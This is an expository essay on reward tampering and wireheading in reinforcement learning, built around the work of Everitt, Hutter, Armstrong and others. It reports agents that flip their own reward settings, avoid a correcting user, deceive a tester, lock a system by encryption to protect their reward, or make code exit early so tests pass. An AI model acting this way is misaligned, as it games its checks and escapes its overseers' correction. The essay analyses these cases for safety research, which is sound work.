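# Reward tampering and the line between the reward system and the environment

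## How reinforcement learning separates the agent, the environment and the reward

An artificial agent trained by reward receives a number that its designers intend as a score for its task. Reward tampering is a failure in which the agent raises that number by improperly influencing the sensors, programs or people that produce it. The main difficulty is deciding which influence is improper, because the agent's job is to change the world around it, and that world includes those sensors, programs and people.

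### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to receive more. Researchers usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the agent chooses an action, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy maximises the expected sum of rewards over all steps.

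The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything that affects what happens next. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) observe that how much this includes depends on where the agent will work. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the positions of the dirt and the obstacles in the house may be enough. For an agent that acts in the world at large, they suggest using the state of the entire universe, as physics describes it. The state then includes the computer that calculates the reward.

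The cleaning robot in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) is a simple example of this scheme. The robot operates in a simulated room of five squares by five, with four patches of dirt and a disposal bin. It has six actions: four moves, one that vacuums up dirt (or empties the collected dirt, if the robot is at the bin), and one that lays a rug over the dirt on its square. Osei wanted the robot to put the dirt in the bin. The reward, however, comes from a sensor that counts the squares where it detects no dirt, and it does not detect dirt under a rug.

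The sensor gives nearly the same score to two hand-written policies, one that covers any dirt it meets and one that always carries dirt to the bin. Over 20 random layouts, the first averaged a sensor score of 24.0, the maximum, and delivered nothing. The second averaged 23.9 and delivered 3.6 of the four loads. Osei then trained a standard learning algorithm on the sensor's score, with small bonuses for approaching the dirt and the bin. After 500 practice episodes, the robot scored 23, laid two rugs and delivered no dirt. The result shows that an ordinary learner found the loophole unaided, but it doesn't measure how common loopholes are, because Osei deliberately put this one in a toy environment with a single fixed map.

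### Where the textbook puts the reward

In the gridworld, the robot, the floor and the scoring rule are separate pieces of code. The divisions are less clear in a physical robot, and the field has a convention for drawing them, which many students learn from the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. They call the learner and decision-maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. A robot's motors, mechanical linkages and sensing hardware usually count as environment, even though they are part of its body, because anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is considered outside it. The boundary does not depend on what the agent knows. An agent might know exactly how its reward is produced and still find the task hard, much as a person can understand how a Rubik's cube works and fail to solve it.

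The reward is also outside the agent by the same test. The robot presumably computes it on a chip inside its own body, but Sutton and Barto treat the computation as external because it defines the agent's task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will.

They also treat the boundary as movable. A driver's actions might be presses on the accelerator, muscle twitches or choices of where to go, depending on what one wants to study. Jiang (2019) points out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that engineers can count the same pre-processing step as part of the agent or part of the environment, and that basic quantities, such as the value function (the reward an agent can expect from a given state onwards), depend on that choice. Jiang is concerned with guarantees for learning algorithms, not with tampering, but the argument also implies that two equivalent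 descriptions of one machine can put the boundary in different places.

The convention places the reward computation outside the agent, in the environment, but doesn't determine whether the agent can change it. The agent's purpose is to change its environment. A cleaning robot cannot change the floor "arbitrarily", because it cannot make dirt vanish just by deciding to, but it can change the floor by driving over it and vacuuming. If its arm can reach the chip that holds its score, nothing in the convention prevents it from changing the chip through equally ordinary actions. Keeping the reward beyond the agent's control is a requirement for whoever builds the system, and the builder may or may not meet it.

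The builder of a simulator does not have to protect the reward from the agent, because code outside the simulated world computes the reward and no action inside that world can change the code. Osei's robot can hide dirt from its sensor, but none of its six actions directly edits the count. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "secure feedback assumption" for the assumption that the reward the agent observes always matches the true reward, which specifies the task. It distinguishes this from the assumption that the specified task captures what the user wants. As coded, Osei's gridworld satisfies the first assumption but violates the second.

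Outside simulators, the secure feedback assumption fails because the agent and the feedback mechanism are in the same causally connected world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that even something as abstract as a board game score must be computed by a physical device, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent with broad enough reach could interfere with that device. The paper also warns that when a human supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

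Kumar and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a personal assistant program learns from its user's ratings. If the program gets the user hooked on games, the user's preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings rise. Kumar and colleagues expect this kind of influence to become the norm as reinforcement learning moves to tasks that need human feedback, and they built a simulator without a protected reward channel to study it.

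### Three rewards and two kinds of hacking

The reward can go wrong on its way to the agent, so Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward function, the implemented reward function and the observed reward. The intended reward function would reward exactly what the designer wants done, which for Osei's robot is delivering dirt to the bin. The implemented reward function is the rule that actually turns information about the state into a number, typically a program on a nearby computer. For the same robot, it counts the squares that read as clean. The observed reward is the number that the agent receives.

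R(S; Θ) denotes the reward that a function with settings Θ gives to state S. The intended reward at time t is R(Sₜ; Θ*), where Θ* stays fixed. The observed reward is R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Θₜ has a time index because the implemented function is an object in the world, and what the agent does at step nine can affect the function at step ten. In the textbook process, the reward function has no time index. The reward system is everything that helps produce the observed reward: the sensors, the code, the stored values, and the people who give feedback.

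Reward hacking means getting a high observed reward without doing the intended task. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) traces it to reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function, and reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward.

Suppose the cleaning robot earns a point for each gram of dirt it picks up. Russell and Norvig (1995) pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence* that some clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and get a good score. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a vacuum cleaner ejects the dust it has collected so that it can collect more. Both agents are gaming the reward rule. The scale weighs correctly, the program adds correctly, and the agent receives exactly what the rule prescribes, but the rule rewards picking up dirt when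 the designer wanted a clean floor.

The robot could instead be given a better rule, a point for every clean square, and a camera to apply it with. If the robot tapes a picture of a spotless floor over the lens, the rule is intact and gives the right answer for the picture it receives, but the picture is false. This is input tampering. The robot could also overwrite the program that applies the rule. Leike and colleagues write that an agent might interfere with the feedback that trains the reward function, the observation the function works from, its code, or the machine register that holds the result. They cite Super Mario World, where a bug lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory raise its own score. They concede that such examples are somewhat contrived.

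Wireheading is an older, looser word for seizing control of one's own reward. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with experiments from 1954 in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains, and pressed it so much that they forgot to eat and sleep.

Gaming and tampering need different remedies. A better reward function can fix gaming, at least in principle, for example by rewarding clean squares instead of grams. It would not prevent tampering, such as putting tape on the lens. Leike and colleagues suggest that designers may have to counter tampering by strengthening the software and hardware around the reward function and protecting the feedback that trains it.

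The line between gaming a reward function and tampering with it is not always clear. Everitt and colleagues class input tampering as a special variety of gaming, in which false input causes the reward function to return the wrong reward. They also have to allow for innocent changes in the input, since a robot that shares its camera with the reward function changes the picture every time it turns its head. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes and closes its eyes. One can say either that the robot exploited a bad rule or that it cut the rule off from its information.

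### How to read a causal influence diagram

Researchers draw causal influence diagrams to work out when an agent could gain from tampering. Each diagram is a graph of the variables in a decision problem, connected by arrows that never form a loop. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for all other variables. A solid arrow means that the first variable can affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what information the agent has when it decides.

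Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. In terms of arrows, the agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a directed path from an action to a reward. The cleaning robot may have an incentive to influence the floor because of the path *action → floor → sensor reading → reward*. Rain also affects the reward by bringing mud into the house, but a robot that seeks only reward has no reason to try to influence the rain, because no arrow runs from the robot to it. Nor does the robot have a reason to avoid scuffing the skirting boards, since no arrow runs from them to the reward.

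Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved a rule of this kind in *Agent Incentives* for problems with a single decision. An incentive requires a path, whatever the probabilities, and whenever there is a path, at least one choice of probabilities produces the incentive. Their example is a system that chooses posts to maximise a user's clicks. The posts affect the clicks directly and also through the user's opinions. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but they fear the path through opinions, because the system could gain by polarising the user into clicking more predictably.

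A path from a variable to the reward means only that the reward can depend on that variable, and it may not actually do so. If the implemented reward function already gives every state the maximum reward, the robot gains nothing by rewriting it, despite the path. So a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot establish one. The analysis also assumes that the agent pursues observed reward and is capable enough to act on what it could gain, which may or may not be true of trained agents.

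When the robot's diagram includes the reward program, it has a second path, *action → program → reward*, beside the one through the floor. Both paths have the same form, and the arrows don't show which is work and which is cheating. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues want the agent to take the path through the states of the world, because the user benefits from those states and rarely from the reward function's settings as such. Someone has to supply this fact about the user, because the diagram doesn't contain it.

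Whether Osei's robot gamed its reward or tampered with it depends on whether the sensor is part of the rule. If the rule includes how the sensor reads a covered square, the rule was a bad one and the robot gamed it. If the rule was "reward clean squares" and the sensor only informs it, the rug blocked the sensor as tape blocks a lens, and the robot tampered. The robot makes the same movements in both accounts. Osei penalised the robot for every rug and for ending an episode with undelivered dirt, and mixed demonstrations of proper cleaning into the training. The retrained robot laid no rugs and delivered two of the four loads. But the penalty relies on a list of wrong ways to make a square read clean, which Osei had to supply. This leaves open what makes one part of the world "reward system" and another part "task".

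## The view that the designer draws the line in a causal model

Osei's rug is hard to classify because nobody stated whether the dirt sensor was part of the scoring rule. Everitt and colleagues (2019, revised 2021) leave this to the designer, who labels some part of the environment as the implemented reward function and states the conditions under which it should come to match the intended one. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by making one of those conditions fail.

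Anyone who trains an agent on a reward relies on such conditions, even if they never write them down. Designers typically assume that the agent will not interfere with the reward function's source code or with the feedback used to train that function. As long as both assumptions hold, the designer has some reason to expect that a high reward means good work, or will once feedback has corrected early mistakes. The line between work and tampering therefore depends on why the designer trusts the reward, and need not match the physical boundary of a machine or the boundary of a program.

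A simple ban on changing the reward function would work less well, because it would forbid some harmless behavior and permit some tampering. Suppose engineers watch a robot every Friday and correct its reward program according to what they see. The robot's ordinary work then helps change the program, which is harmless but would violate the ban. If the robot learns to hide its mistakes on Fridays, the program stops changing, so the ban would allow it. But hiding the mistakes is tampering, because the corrections depend on the engineers seeing the robot's ordinary work.

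### A reward function that the agent can change

In the observed reward R(Sₜ; Θₜ), the settings Θₜ can change from one step to the next, while the intended settings Θ* stay fixed. Everitt and colleagues model the change with a rule that gives the probability of the next settings:

P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ, Θ*, Sₜ, Aₜ)

The reward function's next settings depend on its present settings, the intended settings, the state of the world and the agent's action. The intended settings matter because a user who corrects the reward function moves it towards what they want. The state and the action matter because the agent can help or hinder the correction, or change the settings itself.

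This rule covers both the user's corrections and the agent's interference, so it cannot distinguish them. The distinction comes from the intended conditions, which are formally a set of state-action pairs. A pair belongs to the set if the designer relied on the agent to do nothing worse than that action in that state. The agent tampers when it takes an action outside the set and the settings turn out differently as a result.

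An earlier model, in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), puts the interference at a later point. Each state has a "self-delusion function" that converts the reward before interference into the reward the agent sees. If the agent has made its reward sensor always report 1, the function always returns 1. This model covers a single action and a single reward, whereas a reward function with changeable settings can also represent lasting interference and the legitimate updates it might block.

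### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the model with a small grid that contains one diamond, two rocks and a goal area. The agent moves objects by pushing them, and its task is to gather diamonds in the goal area and leave the rocks out. Two squares, or tiles, hold the reward settings, one for diamonds and one for rocks. Each setting is either +1 or −1, and it flips when the agent stands on its tile. Another tile represents the user. When the agent visits it, both settings go to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At every step, the agent observes this reward:

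Rₜ = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The settings start out reversed, with −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. The agent is intended neither to walk around the user nor to visit the tiles that hold the settings. If it does neither, it passes the user, the settings become correct, and the observed reward equals the intended reward from then on.

The agent can earn more by breaking the conditions. The table gives the reward per step once the objects are in the goal area.

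| What the agent does | Diamond setting | Rock setting | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets both tiles to +1 and gathers everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |
| Avoids the user, leaves the tiles wrong and gathers only the rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Visits the user and gathers only the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the agent observes a reward of 1 for the diamond and 2 for the rocks. The intended function gives 1 for the diamond but subtracts 2 for the rocks. An agent that maximises observed reward will choose this row if it has enough steps left to make up for the detour. It then collects 3 points a step, although the user would be better off with an empty goal area.

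In the second row, the agent walks around the user, and the faulty settings stay as they were. This still counts as tampering because the settings would have changed if the agent had kept to the conditions. An observer who only checked the reward function for unexpected edits would miss it.

A learning algorithm can find such strategies without help. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a blog post on the first version of the paper, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe a variant in which words on the grid spell out the reward rule and the agent can push the words around. A standard reinforcement learning agent quickly discovered that it could get more reward by tampering. It got more reward than an agent that left the words in place, but did much worse at collecting diamonds. The researchers could measure performance separately from reward because they had decided beforehand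 that the task was to collect diamonds.

### The same grid without the labels

Everitt and colleagues concede that nobody can determine, within a standard Markov decision process, whether an agent has tampered with its reward function. The grid shows why. Nothing prevents a modeller from treating the two tiles as part of the state, along with the positions of the rocks, the diamond and the agent. Let the enlarged state be Xₜ = (Sₜ, Θₜ). The reward is then

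r(Xₜ) = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

and r is a single fixed function. It looks at the whole board, tiles included, and always gives the same number for the same board. A board with all three objects in the goal area and both tiles at +1 is worth 3 at the beginning of the episode and at the end. The rules for how the tiles flip become part of the ordinary transition function. In this description no reward function ever changes. The agent moves from boards with low rewards to boards with high ones, as any reinforcement learner should.

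Now suppose the grid belongs to the owner of a sorting yard who sells both gems and stones. Two tiles are switches that open loading bays, one for each material. An item delivered to an open bay earns a point, and an item left at a closed bay gets in the way and loses a point. A third tile resets the switches to an old arrangement in which only the gem bay is open. The owner wants both bays open and everything delivered. The policy in the first row of the table is now correct behaviour, and its observed and intended rewards are both 3.

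The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards are the same in both stories. A test for tampering that uses only these must give the same result for both, so it must be wrong about one of them. The standard model leaves out the difference between the stories, which is that in the first the designer interprets the tiles as a reward function and expects the agent not to avoid the user.

The reward function can't always be recognised by its structure. The tiles in the grid affect only the reward, since they don't move rocks or block paths. But a lamp that its owner wants lit may also affect only the reward, and switching it on is the task. Reward functions can also affect other things. Everitt and colleagues assume they don't for some of their results, but point out that this assumption can fail, for example if an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

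The published program for the example is ambiguous in the same way. DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, a public collection of test environments, includes a version with one diamond, three rocks, four goal squares and no user. Its reward settings start out correct, and the programmers call the tiles that hold them "switches". The agent receives the board as a grid of numbers that represents the switches in the same way as other objects, with 3 for a rock, 4 for a diamond and 5 to 8 for the possible positions of the switches.

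The program keeps a visible score and a hidden score that the agent never sees. A rock in the goal area changes the visible score by +1 or −1, depending on its switch, but always lowers the hidden score by 1. With both switches at +1 and every object in the goal area, the visible score is 4 per step and the hidden score is −2. If someone deleted the hidden score and the programmers' comments, the game would play the same, and nothing left in the program would mark the switches as a reward function.

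The line is harder to draw when the agent's job involves managing the kind of thing that holds its reward. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, a forerunner of the 2019 paper, Everitt and Hutter (2018) imagine an automated system administrator that looks after a computer's memory, storage and network. While monitoring a suspicious process, it finds a variable in memory that correlates almost perfectly with its own reward. It increases the variable, then encrypts the system with its own secret key so that nobody can lower it again. Managing memory and protecting the machine with measures such as encryption are both part of its job, so this variable is off limits only because it represents the reward.

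Everitt and Hutter draw a causal graph for such cases, with separate nodes for the reward function, the reward signal and the observation. The state node covers everything else in the world. Everitt and Hutter describe the boundary between state and observation as a modelling choice. Green arrows mark the influence the designer intended, and red arrows mark all other influence.

Designers face a similar choice when they repair a faulty task. In the grid, they could stop the agent from flipping a setting by subtracting points for each flip or by building a wall around the tile. The first repair changes the reward, and the second changes the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly divides cases of reward hacking into exploits of the scoring rule and exploits of a badly constrained environment. The paper calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because the scoring rule and the constraints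 together specify the task.

### False input and the intended range

An agent can tamper with its inputs as well as with the rule that produces the reward. The best-known model of input tampering is the delusion box, which Ring and Orseau place between an agent and its world in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). The box is a function from observations to observations. At first it passes them through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it at any step. An agent that receives its reward as part of its observation can program the box to show it the maximum reward of 1 forever.

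Ring and Orseau work out when such an agent would use the box. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the existence of the box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, even if the agent would get the full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, this happens once the agent is more than about 67% sure that the box exists.

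Ring and Orseau present this as an argument, not a theorem. Hibbard notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that their arguments are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau also argue that the result depends on what the agent seeks. An agent that seeks knowledge of its environment would not keep using the box, because it learns little from observations it wrote itself.

The delusion box also depends on labels. Ring and Orseau split the whole environment into an "inner" environment and the box, and each action into a program for the box and an action on the inner environment. The agent knows neither split in advance. They write that the whole environment is like any other, except that the agent can modify its inputs before they reach its sensors. Without the split between the inner environment and the box, the agent has only found a part of the world where rewards are high.

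Everitt and colleagues therefore give the designer a second set of labels. They write the observation as Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ), where the new settings Θᴼ describe how features of the world appear in the reward function's input. The designer intends these settings to vary within a certain range, for example when a robot turns its head, and the agent tampers with the input if it pushes them outside that range.

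In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appeared in its latest view of the goal area. It can visit a special tile to add a fake diamond to one of the four squares in its view. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most observed reward by filling all four squares with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

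Everitt and colleagues observe that an agent can hold a picture in front of the camera without changing how the camera relates to the full state of the world. The camera still shows whatever is in front of its lens, and the picture is part of that state. Most people would call this input tampering. The tape suggests a simple test for tampering, which is whether the agent has changed the camera's relation to the world, but that test fails here.

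Whether a picture placed in front of a robot's camera counts as tampering depends on which features of the world the designer says matter for the task. Everitt and colleagues define the relation between the input and those features, loosely, by what would happen to the input if someone changed one of them. If the relevant feature is the position of a diamond, moving the diamond normally changes the image, but a picture blocking the view breaks that relation. If the robot's job is instead to hold printed notices up to a camera at a gate, the relevant feature is the notice, and putting a picture in front of the lens completes the task, even though the camera and the laws of optics are the same.

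The intended range also leaves room for judgement. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have reached its destination. Everitt and Hutter listed this case in 2018 under errors in the observation function, meaning that the receiver was faulty to begin with. The 2021 paper lists it under input tampering. The 2018 classification fits if the intended range covers the receiver as built, bug included, because the car has then exploited a bad measurement. The 2021 classification fits if the range covers only the conditions in which the receiver reports the true position, because the car has then pushed the receiver outside that range by triggering the bug.

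These labels are harder to supply than the labels on a reward function. An implemented reward function takes a string of bits as input, so an engineer can feed it any string and see what it returns. The function that turns the world into camera images takes a state of the world as input, so an engineer who wants to know what it returns when the diamond is behind the sofa has to put the diamond there or trust a simulation.

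### What the labels make possible

Once the designer has supplied the labels, questions about tampering have definite answers. According to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), earlier work on tampering often relied on philosophical arguments or on mathematical models built for one kind of incentive at a time. With labelled diagrams, researchers can study the different kinds in one framework and identify possible incentives from the arrows. They can then compare proposed agents by what each prevents and under which assumptions, as the 2021 paper does for several designs. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter write in their post that with a clear account of the problem a design solves, "we don't have to guess which agents are safe".

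More recent work also starts with labels and makes precise claims afterwards. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a way to build tests for reward hacking on a large scale. The designer takes an existing task and adds opportunities to cheat, such as a mock file system containing a hidden solution file and source code with a bug. The designer also lists the hacks, defining each as a function that returns 1 if a given action after a given observation triggers the hack, and 0 otherwise. A program can then count the listed hacks without a human judge or any disagreement about individual cases. A low count is evidence only about those hacks, because the program misses any that the designer didn't list.

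*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) studies how a neural network might learn to care for people and keep doing so. It uses the distinction between tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input, and treats a falsified report and a hidden observation as two small instances of input tampering. The paper also proves a guarantee about behaviour, which holds if the network's decision depends on its input only through a description of the roles involved, and if the guarantee has been checked for every role that comes up. It is not known whether a large model forms such a description internally. The proof is exact, but it applies only if someone or something has first classified the situation correctly.

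The conditions for tampering also have to be complete. Suppose the designer of the rocks-and-diamonds grid forgets about the user and states only one condition, that the agent should stay off the tiles with the settings. An agent that walks around the user and gathers the two rocks meets this condition. It still observes 2 while the intended reward is −2. The agent makes the same moves as before and the user is no better off, but because the designer left out a condition, the case now counts as gaming a reward function that was wrong from the start instead of tampering.

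A designer could discover the omission by noticing that the rewards differ even though the condition holds. This is easy in a grid, where the intended reward is a line of code. Elsewhere, the intended reward is usually implicit in what the designer wants, and the designer may notice the omission only after an agent has exploited it.

The agent might also divide the world differently from the designer. Everitt and Hutter warned in 2018 that their method assumes objective time steps and objective channels for action and observation, and that subtle errors could arise if the agent's concepts differ. The 2021 paper keeps similar assumptions. A diagram may contain no path from the agent's actions to the reward settings because the designer thought the agent could act only through its motors. If the agent can also affect the settings by heating a nearby chip, the diagram is wrong and can't establish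 that the agent has no incentive to do so.

Two designers can label the same machine differently and get different, definite answers about whether the agent tampered. The user who wants diamonds will say that the agent tampered with the tiles, and the owner of the sorting yard will say that it did its job. One objection is that the definition therefore settles by stipulation whether tampering occurred. Everitt and colleagues can reply that the two people want different things from the machine, so their verdicts should differ. They can add that a designer can state useful conditions without a full account of what they want. A company may be unable to write down what makes a summary good and still know that nobody should edit the program that scores summaries. The reply is less convincing for input tampering, because the designer can't decide whether the picture in front of the camera is a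 fraud or a finished job without already knowing which features of the world the task is about.

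## The view that tampering exists only relative to a goal

Everitt and colleagues ask the designer to say which part of the world is the reward system. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2019 that this may not be enough. Two people can agree on which object produces an agent's reward but disagree about whether the agent tampered with it, because they want different things from the agent.

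### The inspector and the button

In *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019), Armstrong imagines a team that has built an AI and invited someone to help test it. The tester presses a button if the AI seems to be behaving well, and the AI's reward depends entirely on the button. The AI tricks the tester into pressing the button. This looks like a clear case of wireheading.

Armstrong then supposes that the tester is a meddlesome government inspector. The team wants the inspector to press the button and go away, so an AI that tricks the inspector is doing what its owners want. The software and its behaviour are the same as before, but the team now wants the button press itself, whereas before they wanted it as a sign of good behaviour.

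The sorting yard example in the previous section was similar, but it relied on relabeling a reward function as a pair of switches. Armstrong's example needs no relabeling, because the button is the source of the reward in both stories. We can still classify both cases correctly with Everitt and colleagues' definition, because the intended conditions differ. A team that wants an honest test relies on the AI not to deceive the tester, unlike a team that wants to get rid of the inspector.

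Armstrong concludes that there is "no natural category" called wireheading, only wireheading relative to a desired goal. The example supports the claim that wireheading is relative to a goal, because the software and behaviour are the same in both stories and so can't distinguish them. The claim that there is no natural category needs a further premise, that a natural category can't depend on anything outside the thing it classifies. Many useful categories do depend on something outside, such as poison. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs in amounts that people eat safely, but a vet can still be right or wrong about whether it is poisonous to a dog.

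A formal definition of reward hacking has the same shape. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two reward functions. Suppose the first function rewards button presses, giving 1 for tricking the tester and 0.7 for honest work. If the second rewards good behaviour, it might give 0 for the trick and 1 for honest work, which reverses the order and makes the pair hackable. If the second also rewards only getting the tester to press the button, the two functions are identical and no choice of policies can reverse the order. Whether a pair is hackable therefore depends on the goal, but it follows by arithmetic once the goal, the policies and the environment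 are specified. The definition covers reward hacking in general, so it doesn't distinguish tampering from gaming.

The example therefore shows that the line depends on a goal, not that it is arbitrary. People can still disagree about whose goal to use. The government that sent the inspector presumably wants an honest report, and relative to that goal the AI corrupted a measurement. Relative to its owners' goal, it did its job. Both verdicts can be true. (Whether the AI was entitled to deceive the inspector at all is a separate question about legitimate influence on people.)

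Gordon Seidoh Worley took the argument further in a comment on the post, saying that a heroin addict may feel that they are getting what they want, and that this looks like wireheading only to someone who judges the addict's values, for example by the standard of evolution. Armstrong mostly agreed, but replied that addicts can at other moments prefer not to have heroin. He added that he had done things that he didn't want to do before, during or after doing them. If he is right, an observer can't infer a person's goal from their behaviour alone, and someone can wirehead by their own standard.

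Another commenter tried to define wireheading without mentioning a goal. On this definition, an agent wireheads when it modifies itself to set its reward to the maximum, so that nothing in the outside world affects the reward. Armstrong answered that this needs the extra assumption that people don't want the reward at its maximum. The reward function is part of the world, and in principle someone could want it in that state. Hardly anyone does, so the assumption almost always holds in practice.

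In a comment on the same post, Everitt asked whether the argument resembles the claim that agency and intelligence depend on an observer's stance. Armstrong said that it does to some extent and mentioned the philosopher Daniel Dennett. For Dennett, treating something as an agent means predicting its behavior from the beliefs and goals one attributes to it. Whether those predictions come true doesn't depend on the observer's choice to take that stance.

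### Asking for the hack

Some language model developers now deliberately build a version of the inspector case. In one training setup in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a model writes code that a set of tests will check, and it can cheat by making the program exit with a success code before the tests run. One prompt tells the model that an important purpose of the training is to find weaknesses in the tests, and that cheating is therefore "helpful, aligned behavior in this case". The same code that defeats a test of programming skill is then a correct answer, because it exposes a weakness in the tests.

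This technique is called inoculation prompting, and it offers some evidence that the stated goal affects what a model learns from the same behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen 2 7B, trained only on coding answers that cheated. With two of the four prompts that asked for cheating, the model did better after training than before. Four instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated almost every time while the prompt invited them to, and almost never after the researchers removed the invitation.

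*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work that attributes part of this effect to training with any fixed prompt, which the model comes to associate with the behaviour, rather than to the prompt's meaning. It also cites a finding that inoculation only partially protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. The results with unrelated instructions in the 2025 experiment suggest that the prompt's meaning matters too, but the experiments don't show that the models represent anything like the difference between a proxy and a goal.

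### From the reward counter to the domes

Armstrong's first post leaves open a practical question. If the line depends on a goal, which failures to reach that goal count as wireheading? He took this up later in 2019 in *Defining AI wireheading*.

Armstrong's example is an AI that controls the weather and gets a reward for increasing air pressure. Barometers measure the pressure, people decide what signal to send, and a wire carries the signal to a counter inside the AI. Armstrong goes through ways the AI could get the reward, starting at the counter and working outwards.

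The AI could rewrite the counter, modify the wire that leads to it, or threaten the people who decide what goes on the wire. It could also seize all the world's barometers and set them to show high pressure. Armstrong calls all of these clear wireheading. In each case, some part of the system stops reporting what it was meant to report.

Next, the AI builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in extra air. Armstrong calls this clear wireheading too, although the barometers give the true pressure of the air around them, the people report it honestly and the counter adds it up correctly. The measurement fails only because the pressure inside the domes no longer indicates the pressure outside.

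Finally, the AI fills the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide. The pressure really rises everywhere, and the barometers show it. If people wanted higher pressure for better weather, the AI has failed them badly. But Armstrong doubts that it has wireheaded, since it carried out a badly stated goal over the whole area the goal covered.

A single dome around the whole planet, with extra air pumped in, would raise the pressure for everyone, and Armstrong says this wouldn't count as wireheading. The verdict must therefore change somewhere between the small domes and this large one. The table gives rough figures for 10,000 barometers (a number invented for illustration) spaced evenly over the globe, each under a hemispherical dome.

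| Radius of each dome | Share of the atmosphere inside the domes |
|---|---|
| 1 metre | about 5 parts in a million billion |
| 100 metres | about 5 parts in a billion |
| 10 kilometres | about 0.3% |
| 100 kilometres | about 60% |
| One dome around the planet | 100% |

The top row is wireheading and the bottom row isn't, but no row in between is an obvious place to draw the line. The domes would hold half the atmosphere at a radius of about 91 kilometres. If we drew the line there, domes of 90 kilometres would count as wireheading and domes of 92 kilometres would not, although they differ by very little.

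Armstrong accepts this. He wanted a definition with clear cases on both sides and some ambiguous ones in the middle, and a vague boundary doesn't make the clear cases unclear. One commenter argued that the ambiguous cases don't matter, because no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. An AI aiming for high readings will build the smallest domes that work, and one aiming for high pressure on Earth will build the largest. This claim about which cases are likely to come up seems too strong, since an AI told to raise the pressure wherever people live might well build a dome over each town.

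### What "narrow" is measured in

Armstrong's definition starts with a goal, which may be unstated. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards the goal, it manipulates a narrow measurement channel that people intended to measure the goal, and the channel then stops measuring it. The measurement channel is the part of the world whose readings stand in for the property people care about, and it must be "much smaller" than that property. The counter, the wire, the people's statements, the barometers and the air immediately around them are all much smaller than the atmosphere.

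The definition falls between two others that Armstrong finds unsatisfactory. Some papers, including his own, describe one situation with a causal diagram and define wireheading as a specific violation of the diagram's assumptions. He thinks these definitions are correct but don't cover every case. Another definition counts as wireheading any divergence between what an agent should value and the substitute it calculates from its model of the world. He considers this too broad because it includes almost every case in which optimising a proxy defeats the proxy's purpose. Even the carbon dioxide example would count if the agent's model left out which gases the air contains.

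Armstrong's definition has an advantage over a labelled diagram because nobody has to list the channels in advance. A designer might label the barometers and the wire but overlook the air around each barometer. After the AI has built its domes, anyone can still ask whether that air qualifies, but to answer they need to know how to measure narrowness.

The share of air, though a natural measure for the domes, can give the wrong answer. If the barometers stand in cities, 10-kilometre domes would hold a small fraction of the air but a large fraction of the people. Someone who wanted better weather for people would then get much of what they wanted through a channel that is narrow by volume. Size is an even worse measure for software. Four hundred lines of tests may check a ten-line function, so an agent that rewrites the tests has tampered with something forty times larger than the code it was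 supposed to fix.

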